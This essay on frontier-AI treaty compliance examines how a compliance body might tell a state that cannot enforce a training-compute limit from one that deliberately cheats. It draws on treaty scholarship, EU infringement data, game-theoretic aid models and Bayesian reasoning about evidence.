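# Telling inability from deliberate violation when states break AI agreements

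## What counts as inability, and what counts as defection?

States sometimes break international agreements because they lack the staff, laws or money to do what they promised. Others break agreements on purpose because they judge that they will gain from cheating. Scholars of treaties disagree about how common each cause is, but the difference matters to any compliance body, meaning the committee, secretariat or assembly that decides whether a party has kept an agreement and what follows if it has not. Advice and money can make up for missing staff, but they don't stop a government that has decided to cheat. Sanctions, in turn, don't give a country the inspectors it lacks.

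The same problem would arise under an agreement on frontier AI. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, uses that term for highly capable general-purpose models. No compliance body has yet had to judge a breach of such an agreement. For AI there are only proposals, and experience of making the judgement comes from older regimes on climate, ozone, money laundering, chemical and nuclear weapons, and doping in sport.

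### Two invented states

Suppose two states have joined an agreement that bans training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and the operations are the additions and multiplications that chips perform during the run.

State A is a small country with one large data centre. A foreign company owns the building and rents out the chips over the internet. A customer whom neither the company nor the government ever identifies rents 2,000 chips for three weeks and trains a model with about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, 50% over the limit. State A has no law requiring the company to make know-your-customer checks, which establish who a provider's customers are and what they use its service for. Four officials in the communications ministry handle all AI matters, and none of them could have told from outside what the chips were doing.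 The government learns of the run months later, from abroad.

State B is a major power with its own AI companies, a well-staffed regulator and a good intelligence service. Its government installs 20,000 chips in a facility it does not declare to the compliance body, and trains a model there for two months. The run takes about 4 × 10^25 operations, forty times the limit. The officials in charge know the rule and break it because they want the model.

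The two violations look much the same on paper, because in both cases somebody carried out a prohibited run on the state's territory and the state did not report it.

### Could the state comply, and did it try?

State A's problem is incapacity, meaning it lacks the laws, staff, money, skill or control over its territory needed to keep the agreement. State B's is deliberate defection, meaning its government could comply but chooses to violate the agreement. Deliberate laxity falls between the two. Private actors break the rules, and a government that could enforce them chooses not to. State A's case would be laxity if it had a good law and a competent regulator, but the minister told the regulator to leave the data centre alone because it pays a lot of tax.

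Two questions sort these cases.

| | The state tried to comply | The state did not try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It could not comply | Incapacity (State A, if it made an effort) | Incapacity together with indifference |
| It could comply | Failure despite working controls | Deliberate defection (State B) or deliberate laxity |

The bottom left cell holds states with sound controls that someone evaded, for instance with forged company papers good enough to fool a careful provider. No system of checks catches everyone, so one such failure is weak evidence against the government. The top right cell is harder to deal with, because a government may be unable to police its data centre and also have never drafted a law, asked for help or answered a letter. Money alone will probably not bring that state into compliance, even though it does lack the means to comply.

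Feigned incapacity is deliberate defection that a government presents as inability. It has no cell of its own in the table because it consists of a government misstating which cell its state belongs in. For example, State B would be feigning incapacity if, after another country found the facility, its foreign minister blamed a rogue contractor and said the regulator had been too stretched to notice, though State A could truthfully give the same explanation.

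Inability and defection are both matters of degree, and inability is hard to define. In one sense State A could always have complied, since its police could have cut the power to the building. That would have stopped the run, but also every lawful customer's work and perhaps the country's largest foreign investment. Almost no state is ever unable to comply if we count every possible measure, however damaging, while almost every state is if we count only painless ones. A usable test has to consider what the state could have done without taking on a greater burden than others can reasonably expect it to bear. Due diligence is a related idea in law, a duty to make a reasonable effort rather than to achieve a result.

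A state's present inability is sometimes the result of its earlier choices. State A could do little in the three weeks that the training run lasted, but it had perhaps three years between joining the agreement and the start of the run, which was long enough to write a know-your-customer law. Its position also changes once the government has heard about the run. If a second anonymous customer appeared a year later and there was still no law, State A would move to the right of the table, even if its four officials were as overworked as before.

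### When a government is of two minds

Parts of a government may disagree about whether to comply. Imagine that State B's technology ministry declares every facility it knows of, while the army runs the hidden one and turns the ministry's inspectors away at the gate. The ministry cannot comply because the army refuses to. A compliance body deals with State B as a whole, so if the president could order the gate open and does not, the violation is the president's choice. If the army would ignore such an order, the government lacks control over part of its own territory. That is incapacity by the definition above, though training inspectors will not fix it. Pressure on State B may also fall hardest on the ministry, the one part of the government that wanted to comply.

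Other governments lose control of territory to an outside power. Ukraine dealt with this in advance when it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in May 2025. The Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records Ukraine's declaration that the convention will not apply to areas under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains full control of its border and restores constitutional order there. This is an unusually clear claim of incapacity because the government made it before any violation, limited it to a particular area, and stated the condition under which it lapses.

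A more ordinary mixture of the two arises when a state gives enforcement low priority. A country might have a proper law and a regulator of 300 people, with only two working on data centres because voters complain about online fraud and not about training runs. Nobody in the government decided to let a prohibited run go ahead, but the government made little effort to prevent one. Whether that counts as laxity depends on whether someone made a choice. A minister who read warnings from the two-person unit and refused it more staff did choose, and could have chosen otherwise. If the warnings never left the unit, the state looks more like one that cannot organise itself, and advice on how to run the regulator might help.

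### Why proposed agreements count chips

The limit in the two cases is a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised AI chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. The figure of 10^24 comes from the draft agreement in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' (2025) *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would prohibit training above that level and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, also recommends a treaty with a compute threshold.

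Chips appeal to treaty designers because they are hard to hide, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset without leaving much trace. AI chips are expensive physical objects, few firms can make them, and frontier training takes thousands at once. Analysts compare facilities with different hardware by converting their chips into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, an amount that cost around $500,000 in 2025.

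The cap on unmonitored chips protects the prohibition on training runs above 10^24 operations much better than it protects the monitoring rule, which starts at 10^22. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a real run might achieve 40% of that, or about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. At that rate, reaching 10^24 takes roughly 29,000 chip-days, which is about a month for a thousand chips and about five years for 16. The same 16 chips would pass 10^22 in under three weeks. Coarser number formats could halve these times.

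Compute is still a stand-in for what a model can do, which is what governments worry about. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a warning that rules tied to training compute may quickly go out of date, partly because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and on the computing power used to run it. Scher and colleagues concede that better development methods would weaken their scheme, so they would also restrict some research. This also makes violations harder to classify, because a state could keep strictly to the compute limit while its developers get around its purpose, and neither inability nor defection describes that case.

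Verification means checking that parties do what they have agreed and declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers compute use on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, and divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must establish that declared uses are what the state reports them to be, and that no undeclared uses exist. In older inspection regimes, these are called the correctness and completeness of declarations. The paper further divides undeclared uses into unexplained activity at known data centres and activity at undisclosed ones. State A's violation is of the first kind and State B's is of the second. This difference is suggestive, but it does not settle the cause, because a government can cheat at a known site and a weak one can overlook a warehouse full of smuggled chips.

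The available tools mostly help establish what happened. Baker and colleagues describe six layers: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that states could get around the hardware layers until the engineering has improved a good deal, whereas the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that serious effort could make rules on AI in data centres verifiable within a few years. A perfect sensor in State A's data centre would have revealed the run but not why the ministry had no law, which an interview might have revealed.

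Baker and colleagues suggest that a party that refuses to cooperate with verification could count as having broken a procedural rule, and that others might presume it is hiding something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This presumption seems fair against State B. Inspectors would naturally ask State A, as the host state, for access to the data centre on its territory and for customer records, but it has no legal power to enter the building and does not hold the records. Its failure to supply them would look like refusal unless the compliance body first asked what State A was able to supply.

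### What states have agreed by late 2026

The newest commitment is the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a political declaration issued on 9 November 2026. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies as signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands listed nine of each in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), with neither the United States nor China among them. By 23 November, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, shared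 warnings about serious incidents, and compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers promise to be able to shut their models down, including during training. The Dutch text lists verification among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian version does not use the word. Neither version contains a compute threshold or creates a compliance body, and the French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a global framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives his deadline as one year. His outline, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), includes independent oversight and support to help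 every country put the safeguards into practice. He has also proposed a fund for building capacity. These proposals address the problem of State A, but the framework does not exist yet.

The one treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. By late October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed, but only the EU had ratified, so the convention was not in force. Even in force, it would not cover the two invented cases. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty concerns how AI affects people's rights, excludes national defence and most research and development, and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. Some binding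 laws, including the EU's AI Act, use thresholds, as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes, but these trigger duties for developers and do not cap training. As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on frontier training is in force, so neither State A's customer nor State B's government would be breaking one.

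## Why should the cause of a violation change the response?

If a binding limit on training existed, a compliance body would have to decide what to do about State A and State B. Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s over how to respond to treaty violations. The managerial school thinks governments seldom break treaties on purpose, so the sensible response is usually to help them comply. The enforcement school thinks governments cheat when cheating benefits them, and that demanding treaties need a credible threat of punishment.

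### Violations that nobody planned

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, gave the managerial view its best-known form. They trace most apparent violations to unclear wording, limited capacity and the slow pace of change. Governments can read a vague clause differently in good faith. Some lack the officials, expertise or money to do what they promised. A treaty that requires a whole industry to change takes years to take effect, so a state that is on course can look like a violator if others check too early. As lawyers, they think of these causes as defences, and if the other parties accept a defence, then strictly speaking there was no violation.

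Their account of capacity starts by distinguishing two kinds of promise. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and any government, however poor, can refrain from testing. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% is harder to keep because power companies and drivers produce the gas. The government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them, all of which takes money and technical judgement. State B broke a promise of the first kind, whereas State A failed to keep one of the second. Even rich states sometimes fail to keep the second kind. Inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where governments presumably had as much will and ability to control exports as any.

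Their clearest evidence comes from the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. Four years after states signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their use of ozone-destroying chemicals, as it required. The parties set up a group of experts, which found that most of the states that had fallen short were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical assistance, so fining them would not have produced the figures.

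Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend technical and financial help, more openness about what each state is doing, and better ways to settle disputes over what an agreement means. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. Their 1995 book *The New Sovereignty* calls coercion "as misguided as it is costly" if wilful disobedience is not the main problem.

They accept that some violations are wilful, and expect persuasion to expose them. A suspected government has to give reasons, other governments examine them, and a government that is cheating eventually runs out of excuses. Their example is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, but this one stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. Moscow claimed for years that it was for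 tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. The treaty survived throughout. The case shows that talk can separate an excuse from a violation, but it is weaker evidence that talk works alone, because Washington had made progress on further arms agreements depend on the radar.

The larger weakness is that nobody has counted the violations. Chayes and Chayes concede that the general level of compliance cannot be measured and that the propensity to comply is an assumption they adopt because it is useful. Their claim that wilful violations are infrequent rests mainly on familiarity with foreign affairs.

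### Easy promises

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment is rare. They denied that this makes punishment unnecessary, because governments choose treaties they expect to keep. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has harmed the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, choosing easier pieces that they could play with less rehearsal.

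Researchers can observe compliance only with treaties that states were willing to make, which tend to be ones that few members want to break. This selection problem makes a high rate of compliance weak evidence about what would happen under a harder treaty. To correct for it, researchers need to know a treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

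Many arms control treaties are shallow. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at what the two superpowers already had or were building. The second would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20%. Neither unclear drafting nor incapacity explains these excesses very well, because a navy that can build a heavy cruiser knows roughly how much it weighs.

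Trade followed a similar pattern. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the United States limited sugar imports and Japan restricted beef and citrus. Both governments had capable customs services, but domestic producers wanted protection. A government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When states negotiated deeper cuts in trade barriers in the early 1990s, they also abolished the veto and made retaliation nearly automatic under the new World Trade Organization. Downs and colleagues believe the deeper cuts would have been impossible without these changes.

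Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oily water a tanker could discharge, and captains often ignored them because nobody was watching at sea. Then a new rule required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and nearly all owners complied. Chayes and Chayes take this to show the value of a rule that officials can easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Both features probably mattered, because a port can detain violators only if it can identify them.

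### How much punishment does a deep treaty need?

Downs and colleagues use a simple model of tariffs to connect depth with punishment. Two states each charge 100% and can agree to equal cuts. Each would do better still by raising its own tariff while the other keeps its word, and as the cuts get deeper this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. After a violation, the other state abandons the treaty for a number of periods. Write *G* for the one-period gain from cheating, *L* for what the cheat loses in each period of punishment, and δ for the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. Then a punishment of *n* periods deters cheating if

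*G* ≤ *L* × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

With δ at 0.95, as in their example, two periods of punishment outweigh a gain of up to about 1.85 times *L*, which is enough to support a tariff cut of 5%. Permanent punishment outweighs a gain of up to 19 times *L* and supports a cut of about 37%. No threat to abandon the treaty, even permanently, can support a deeper cut. The model also implies that the punishment must match the cheat's gain, which may differ greatly from the victims' loss.

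Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, looked for this relationship in fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions beyond non-binding arbitration, ten named specific penalties or procedures, and five were too vague to classify. Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement for the strength of its enforcement and for the change in behaviour since signature, and found a correlation of 0.74. So states tend to attach penalties to their more demanding agreements. Downs acknowledges that it is harder to tell whether the penalties cause compliance, because there are too few demanding agreements without penalties to compare. The behaviour score also overstates how demanding the agreements were, since it includes changes that would have happened anyway.

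Some cases are awkward for this school too. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons without any enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues doubt that this treaty and its immediate successors were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would serve as the comparison has disappeared. But that system was still in place in 1987.

The two schools agree more than their slogans suggest. Downs accepts that most treaties need little enforcement and that joint problem-solving often suits them best. The schools still disagree, mainly about deep treaties and about whether incapacity is really involuntary, given that politicians often find staff for oversight once a scandal has made voters care.

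### Evidence from the European Union

The European Union is a better place to test these ideas, because one body, the European Commission, pursues violations of common rules by states that differ in size, wealth and administrative quality. Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, describes how the Commission combines help and pressure in what he calls a management-enforcement ladder. The ladder begins with regional funds, extra time for new members, and guidance on unclear rules. If the Commission suspects a violation, it holds informal talks, which remove cases that arose from misunderstanding. It can then send a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion setting out the legal case, and finally refer the state to the European Court of Justice. Since 1993, a state that ignores the court's judgment has also faced financial penalties.

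Most cases end early. The table gives Tallberg's figures for 1978–2000. Each percentage is the share of formal notices that reached the later stage.

| | Formal notices | Reasoned opinions | Referrals to the court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 779 | 103 (13%) | 22 (3%) |
| Italy | 1,970 | 1,010 (51%) | 396 (20%) |
| Twelve states together | 15,577 | 5,900 (38%) | 1,737 (11%) |

These numbers alone cannot separate the effect of help from that of pressure. Some governments would have corrected the problem anyway, and some of the Commission's suspicions may have been wrong. The introduction of fines is more informative. Before 1993, governments left a growing number of judgments unimplemented, some for many years. Between 1997 and 2000 the Commission proposed penalties in 21 cases, at 6,000 to 264,000 euros a day, and a state held out until it had to pay in only one of them. France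 settled a case in which it had ignored a judgment for eleven years, and a lack of competent officials is unlikely to explain that delay.

Tallberg finds evidence that both motives and incapacity lay behind violations. The EU modelled its air pollution rules on German law, so Germany had little to change, while Spanish authorities refused to implement the rules because of the cost. In Finland, by contrast, the self-governing Åland Islands had their own legislative powers, which delayed the country's compliance with a range of EU laws. After Finland reached an arrangement with the islands, proceedings against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999.

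To separate such cases, Tallberg counts a violation as incapacity only if the central government could not have secured compliance by itself. A government that says it cannot comply because an interest group objects, but still has the final decision, has chosen not to comply. This rule is useful for judging excuses, though rather strict for State A, whose government could pass a law on its own but could not enforce it with four officials.

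Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, used a dataset of more than 6,300 violations to study why some members break EU law more often than others. They tested hypotheses from the enforcement school, the managerial school and a third approach based on the legitimacy of rules, both separately and in combination. Politically powerful states committed the most violations, and small states with efficient bureaucracies committed the fewest. The enforcement and managerial schools each explain part of this pattern, since power helps a government resist pressure and a good bureaucracy helps it do what it has agreed to do. But the study compares countries' overall records, and a powerful state with a poor record may still have an honest excuse in a particular case.

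In the later *Why Noncompliance*, Börzel again points to power and administrative capacity, along with how controversial a law is at home. Governments that loudly criticise the EU tend to comply better than those that support it, so a government's praise for an agreement is poor evidence that it broke the agreement by accident.

*Law and Order in the European Union*, an analysis of violations from 1978 to 2002, concludes that neither school explains the differences between countries, and instead emphasizes how freely governments can act without their parliaments. Part of this disagreement is about labels, because Tallberg treats slow parliamentary procedure as a form of incapacity. But it also matters in practice, because a government waiting for its parliament may need only more time or a faster procedure, rather than money or threats.

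### What help and pressure can change

Help mostly improves a state's ability to comply, while pressure mostly changes its motive. Suppose State A could police its data centre properly with a new law, eight more trained officials and $5 million a year. A fine of $20 million would not train those officials, and would take away money that could have paid for four years of policing. If State A expected such a fine every year for training runs it could not prevent, it might sensibly leave the agreement, and inspectors would then lose whatever access they had to its data centre. A model law, a grant and some training could remove the problem within a year or two. Pressure can still get a minister to take up a neglected bill, provided the state can meet the deadline.

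State B will cheat if it expects to gain from it. If its government values the secret model at $2 billion and sees a one-in-four chance of being caught, a penalty must exceed $8 billion to deter it. Better detection would also help, since at a one-in-two chance the penalty would only need to exceed $4 billion. Training its regulators would change none of these numbers. Aid could even make things worse, because a grant for inspectors frees up other money for chips, and technical advice on monitoring might teach the government what inspectors look for. Downs also points to moral hazard, because other states may take compliance less seriously if violators receive money.

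A compliance body could try to avoid diagnosing the cause by offering every state help and threatening those that do not improve. This is roughly how the EU works, and Tallberg finds a similar mixture in the ozone regime, where persistent cases such as Russia's improved only after threats of penalties. He also reports that environmental sanctions have worked especially well when they withdrew assistance. But State B receives no assistance to withdraw. The EU approach is also slow, and State B's training run takes only two months, so the model would exist before a committee had finished offering advice.

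### How deep is a limit on training runs?

The declarations states have made so far are mostly shallow. Developers would presumably want to be able to shut down their own models even without the Paris Call. A ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would be much deeper. Leading developers already use more than ten times that amount, so the ban would forbid much of what they now do, and the states that host them would give up commercial and military advantages they expect from better models. The reasoning of Downs and colleagues implies that such a ban would need correspondingly heavy penalties.

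The depth differs between parties, however, just as the EU's air pollution rules were easy for Germany and costly for Spain. State A has no AI companies and loses almost nothing by promising not to train large models. It struggles only to police other people's use of chips on its territory. State B can comply by leaving its own chips switched off, but has to give up something it badly wants. The managerial school therefore describes State A's position better, and the enforcement school describes State B's. The states with the strongest reasons to cheat would mostly be major powers, and Börzel and colleagues found that the major powers were also the worst offenders in the EU.

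Chayes and Chayes would add that few regimes need perfect compliance. Most American drivers slightly exceed the speed limit, and the police allow it. How much noncompliance the members of an AI agreement could tolerate would depend on what they feared from it. They could probably accept State A's overrun if its government then closed the gap. A secret run like State B's would give rivals a strong reason to start their own.

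## How much can be inferred from the failure alone?

The advice to help State A and press State B is useful only if you can tell which state is which. At first, a compliance body may know only that a prohibited run took place on a state's territory. *Enforcement and capacity building in international cooperation* (Urpelainen, 2010) presents a game-theoretic model of a similar problem. In the model, a wealthy donor gives a poor recipient aid in exchange for carrying out a policy. The recipient has limited capacity, so when the policy fails, the donor cannot be sure whether the recipient disobeyed or made an honest error.

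### What a failure reveals

In a simple version of the game, the donor pays aid worth *x* in each period, and the recipient decides whether to make an effort that costs it 1. The donor sees only whether the policy appears to have worked. The policy appears to have failed with probability *p* if the recipient makes the effort, and with a higher probability *q* if it defects. A shortage of staff or skill raises *p*, because honest efforts fail more often. Good monitoring raises *q*, because fewer defections pass for compliance.

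For a weak recipient, let *p* be 0.4 and *q* be 0.7. An apparent failure is then 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as probable if the recipient defected as if it tried. This figure is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' theorem, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives for comparing two explanations, uses it to update the odds:

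odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence.

Suppose the donor initially put the probability of defection at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The failure raises the odds to 1.75 to 4, a probability of about 30%. If training and better monitoring had changed *p* to 0.1 and *q* to 0.9, the ratio would be 9, and the same failure would raise the probability from 20% to 69%. So a failure is much stronger evidence of defection when a state has working controls than when it has weak ones.

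A good detector of violations may still reveal nothing about motive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a power meter was used to detect training hidden among other work, and even the best disguise went undetected after a day in only about one run in seven. But such a meter would detect training by State A's anonymous customer as readily as training by State B's army.

### Punishing recipients that tried

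The donor has to respond to the failure itself because it cannot tell which failures are dishonest. If it forgave them all, the recipient could skip the effort every time and blame bad luck. The donor will therefore sometimes punish a recipient that tried.

Suppose both sides suspend cooperation for one period after every apparent failure and then start again. Write *d* for the recipient's discount factor, the same quantity as δ in the tariff model, and *V* for the value of its whole future at the start of a cooperative period, if it always tries. Then

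*V* = *x* − 1 + *d*[(1 − *p*)*V* + *p* × *dV*].

The recipient gets the aid and pays for the effort. In the next period it is either cooperating again, which is worth *V*, or suspended, which is worth only *dV* because it must wait a period before cooperation resumes. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = (*x* − 1) / [(1 − *d*)(1 + *dp*)].

Skipping the effort once saves 1 now but raises the chance of suspension by *q* − *p*. A suspension costs the recipient *V* − *dV* in the next period, which it discounts by *d*. Effort therefore pays if 1 ≤ *d*(*q* − *p*)(1 − *d*)*V*. Putting in the value of *V*, the condition becomes

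1 ≤ *d*(*q* − *p*)(*x* − 1) / (1 + *dp*).

The table works out the right side for aid of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| *p* | *q* | Right side | Does cooperation hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.60 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.99 | No, narrowly |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.14 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.98 | Yes |

The second and third rows both widen the gap between *p* and *q* from 0.3 to 0.5. Better monitoring still leaves cooperation just below the threshold, while better capacity raises it above. This is because honest failures also lead to suspension, and the more often the recipient is suspended whatever it does, the less future cooperation it can protect by complying.

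If the condition holds, the recipient always tries. The donor can work this out, so it knows any failure was honest, but it has to suspend cooperation anyway. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, had analysed the same difficulty in cartels. Firms see the market price but not each other's output, so a low price may mean that a member has secretly produced too much or that demand is weak. The cartel holds together because a low enough price sets off a price war, even when nobody has cheated.

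A donor that cannot improve the signal could make the suspension longer. With *p* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.7, a three-period suspension makes effort worthwhile, while one or two periods do not. But an honest recipient would then spend about 55% of its time suspended. Harsh penalties may also affect the people who report failures. In *A strategic theory of effective monitoring arrangements for international institutions*, Sanchez and Urpelainen (2014) model monitors who may neglect to collect information or collude with the state they are watching, and find that institutions can improve monitoring by avoiding ruthless sanctions. Under the three-period suspension, if inspectors who disliked the penalty kept quiet about a third of the failures they saw, *p* and *q* would both fall by a third, and effort would no longer be worthwhile.

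The model also assumes that ending a suspension restores the situation that existed before it. That is reasonable for aid payments, which can stop for a year and resume. It is much less reasonable for a limit on training runs if suspension lets the other members train above it, because the models they produce will still exist afterwards. An AI agreement would work better if it suspended something that members can restore, such as chip deliveries or access to shared research.

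### When the donor profits from failure

Under mutual suspension, both sides want the recipient to become more capable. Suppose the donor values the policy at 8 per period and so gains 4 after paying for the aid. With *p* at 0.4 and three-period suspensions, cooperation runs only 45% of the time and the donor averages about 1.8 per period. If training lowered *p* to 0.1, a one-period suspension would be enough, cooperation would run 91% of the time, and the donor would average about 3.6. The donor should therefore be willing to pay up to 1.8 per period for that training.

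Urpelainen finds that this common interest disappears if the donor can demand compensation for an apparent failure. The donor then builds capacity only if cooperation is otherwise impossible. Suppose the recipient pays compensation *c* in the period after a failure, while cooperation continues. Effort is worthwhile for the recipient if 1 ≤ *d*(*q* − *p*)*c*, so with *p* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.7, as before, the donor has to charge about 3.7 per failure. An honest recipient fails four times in ten, and its expected payments are worth *p*/(*q* − *p*), or 1.33 for each period of cooperation. Training that lowered *p* to 0.1 would cut this to 0.17, so the donor would lose 1.17 per period in compensation on top of paying for the training.

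The donor could reduce the aid to recover some of that loss, but it would still have little reason to pay for training. Compensation moves money from one side to the other without interrupting the policy, so reducing failures creates no extra cooperation for them to share. The exception is a recipient so weak that it would refuse the terms. With *p* at 0.6, its expected payments would be 6 a period, while it gains only 3 from the aid after paying for the effort. The donor must then help with training or increase the aid to get an agreement.

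Urpelainen uses this result to explain why governments often regard mutual suspension as legitimate even though it also hurts the victim of the failure. A state that loses something each time it punishes has a reason to prevent honest failures. If an AI agreement gave the money from fines to its wealthier members, or used it to fund inspectors, the states best able to help State A would have less reason to do so. The model is less informative about State B, which receives no aid.

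### Adding a second and a third sign

A compliance body needs evidence beyond the failure itself to make a better diagnosis. Suppose it has confirmed a violation and, from experience with similar cases, puts the probability of deliberate defection at 20% and incapacity at 80%. It then asks for the regulator's records from the weeks in question and learns that they have disappeared. Assume that this happens in 30% of defections and 5% of cases of incapacity. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds of defection rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the odds to 36:4, a probability of 90%.

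The strength of a sign as evidence of deliberate violation depends on the ratio of how often it appears in deliberate violations to how often it appears in cases of inability, not on how common it is overall. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow 2013) compares evidence that appears in 1 in 100 harmful cases and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones with evidence that appears in 1 in 5 harmful cases and 4 in 5 harmless ones. The rare evidence points strongly to harm, with a ratio of 10, while the common evidence has a ratio of 0.25 and points the other way. A missed reporting deadline could easily be of the second kind, because weak states often miss deadlines, as the ozone treaty's members did, while a government with something to hide has good reason to report on time.

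The step from 60% to 90% is correct only if the signs are independent once we know which explanation is true, so that the first sign makes the second no more or less likely. Signs of weakness often fail this test because they have a common cause. Suppose the second sign is that two officials gave contradictory accounts, which too happens in 30% of defections and 5% of cases of incapacity. Officials in a ministry with no working archive can't check their memories against records, so the figure might be 20% among incapable states whose records are missing. If it stays at 30% for defectors, the second sign has a ratio of only 1.5 once the first is known, and the probability of defection is 69% instead of 90%.

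In the extreme case, the second sign adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras pointed at the same spot from a similar angle. If someone who resembles the suspect walks past, both cameras will record the same wrong person. Two intelligence services that rely on one informant have the same problem, and a committee that counts their reports as separate evidence will be far too confident.

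Courts have made the mistake of treating related events as independent. In Los Angeles in the 1960s, a jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins of robbery after a mathematician multiplied the probabilities of six features of the robbers to get 1 in 12 million. Two of the features, a beard and a moustache, tend to go together, and nobody had a reliable source for the individual probabilities. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction. In the British case of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died, a paediatrician squared a 1 in 8,543 chance of a cot death to get 1 in 73 million, though genes or surroundings can put a whole family at risk.

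Another mistake in the Clark case was to treat the rarity of two natural deaths in one family as evidence of murder, without considering that double murders by a mother are also rare. Using a rough murder rate and the same questionable multiplication, the encyclopedia puts the chance of a double murder at 1 in 100 million, which would still make natural deaths the more likely explanation. It would be a similar mistake to argue that State B's government must have known about the 20,000 chips because a competent regulator could hardly overlook them. The government may well have known, but showing this also requires considering how often governments like State B's hide such a facility, and how likely the evidence would be if they did.

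### Where does the 20% come from?

No one has a record of violations of AI agreements from which to calculate a starting probability. One remedy is to try a range of starting probabilities and see whether the conclusion changes. In an American paternity case, a genetic test matched the defendant and would have matched only 1 in 1,121 unrelated men. Any starting probability above 0.8% then leads to a probability of paternity above 90%, so the parties had little need to agree on one. Signs with a ratio of 6 are much weaker. Two independent signs of that strength raise a starting probability of 5% to about 65%, and one of 50% to 97%, so two members of a compliance body could accept the same evidence and still disagree about the verdict.

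Statistics from other treaties would narrow the range, but using them raises a problem of fairness. For example, the starting estimate for State B might be set higher because powerful states have a poor record in the EU. Philosophers of law discuss a similar case in which a thousand people attend a rodeo, only 499 pay, and no tickets are issued. Any spectator chosen at random probably sneaked in, yet most people feel that the organisers should not win a lawsuit against one on that basis alone. The estimate also depends on which group is used, since State B is a major power but may also be one of the states that have kept every arms treaty they signed. I expect governments would accept group statistics as a reason to inspect a state more closely, but not as grounds for condemning it.

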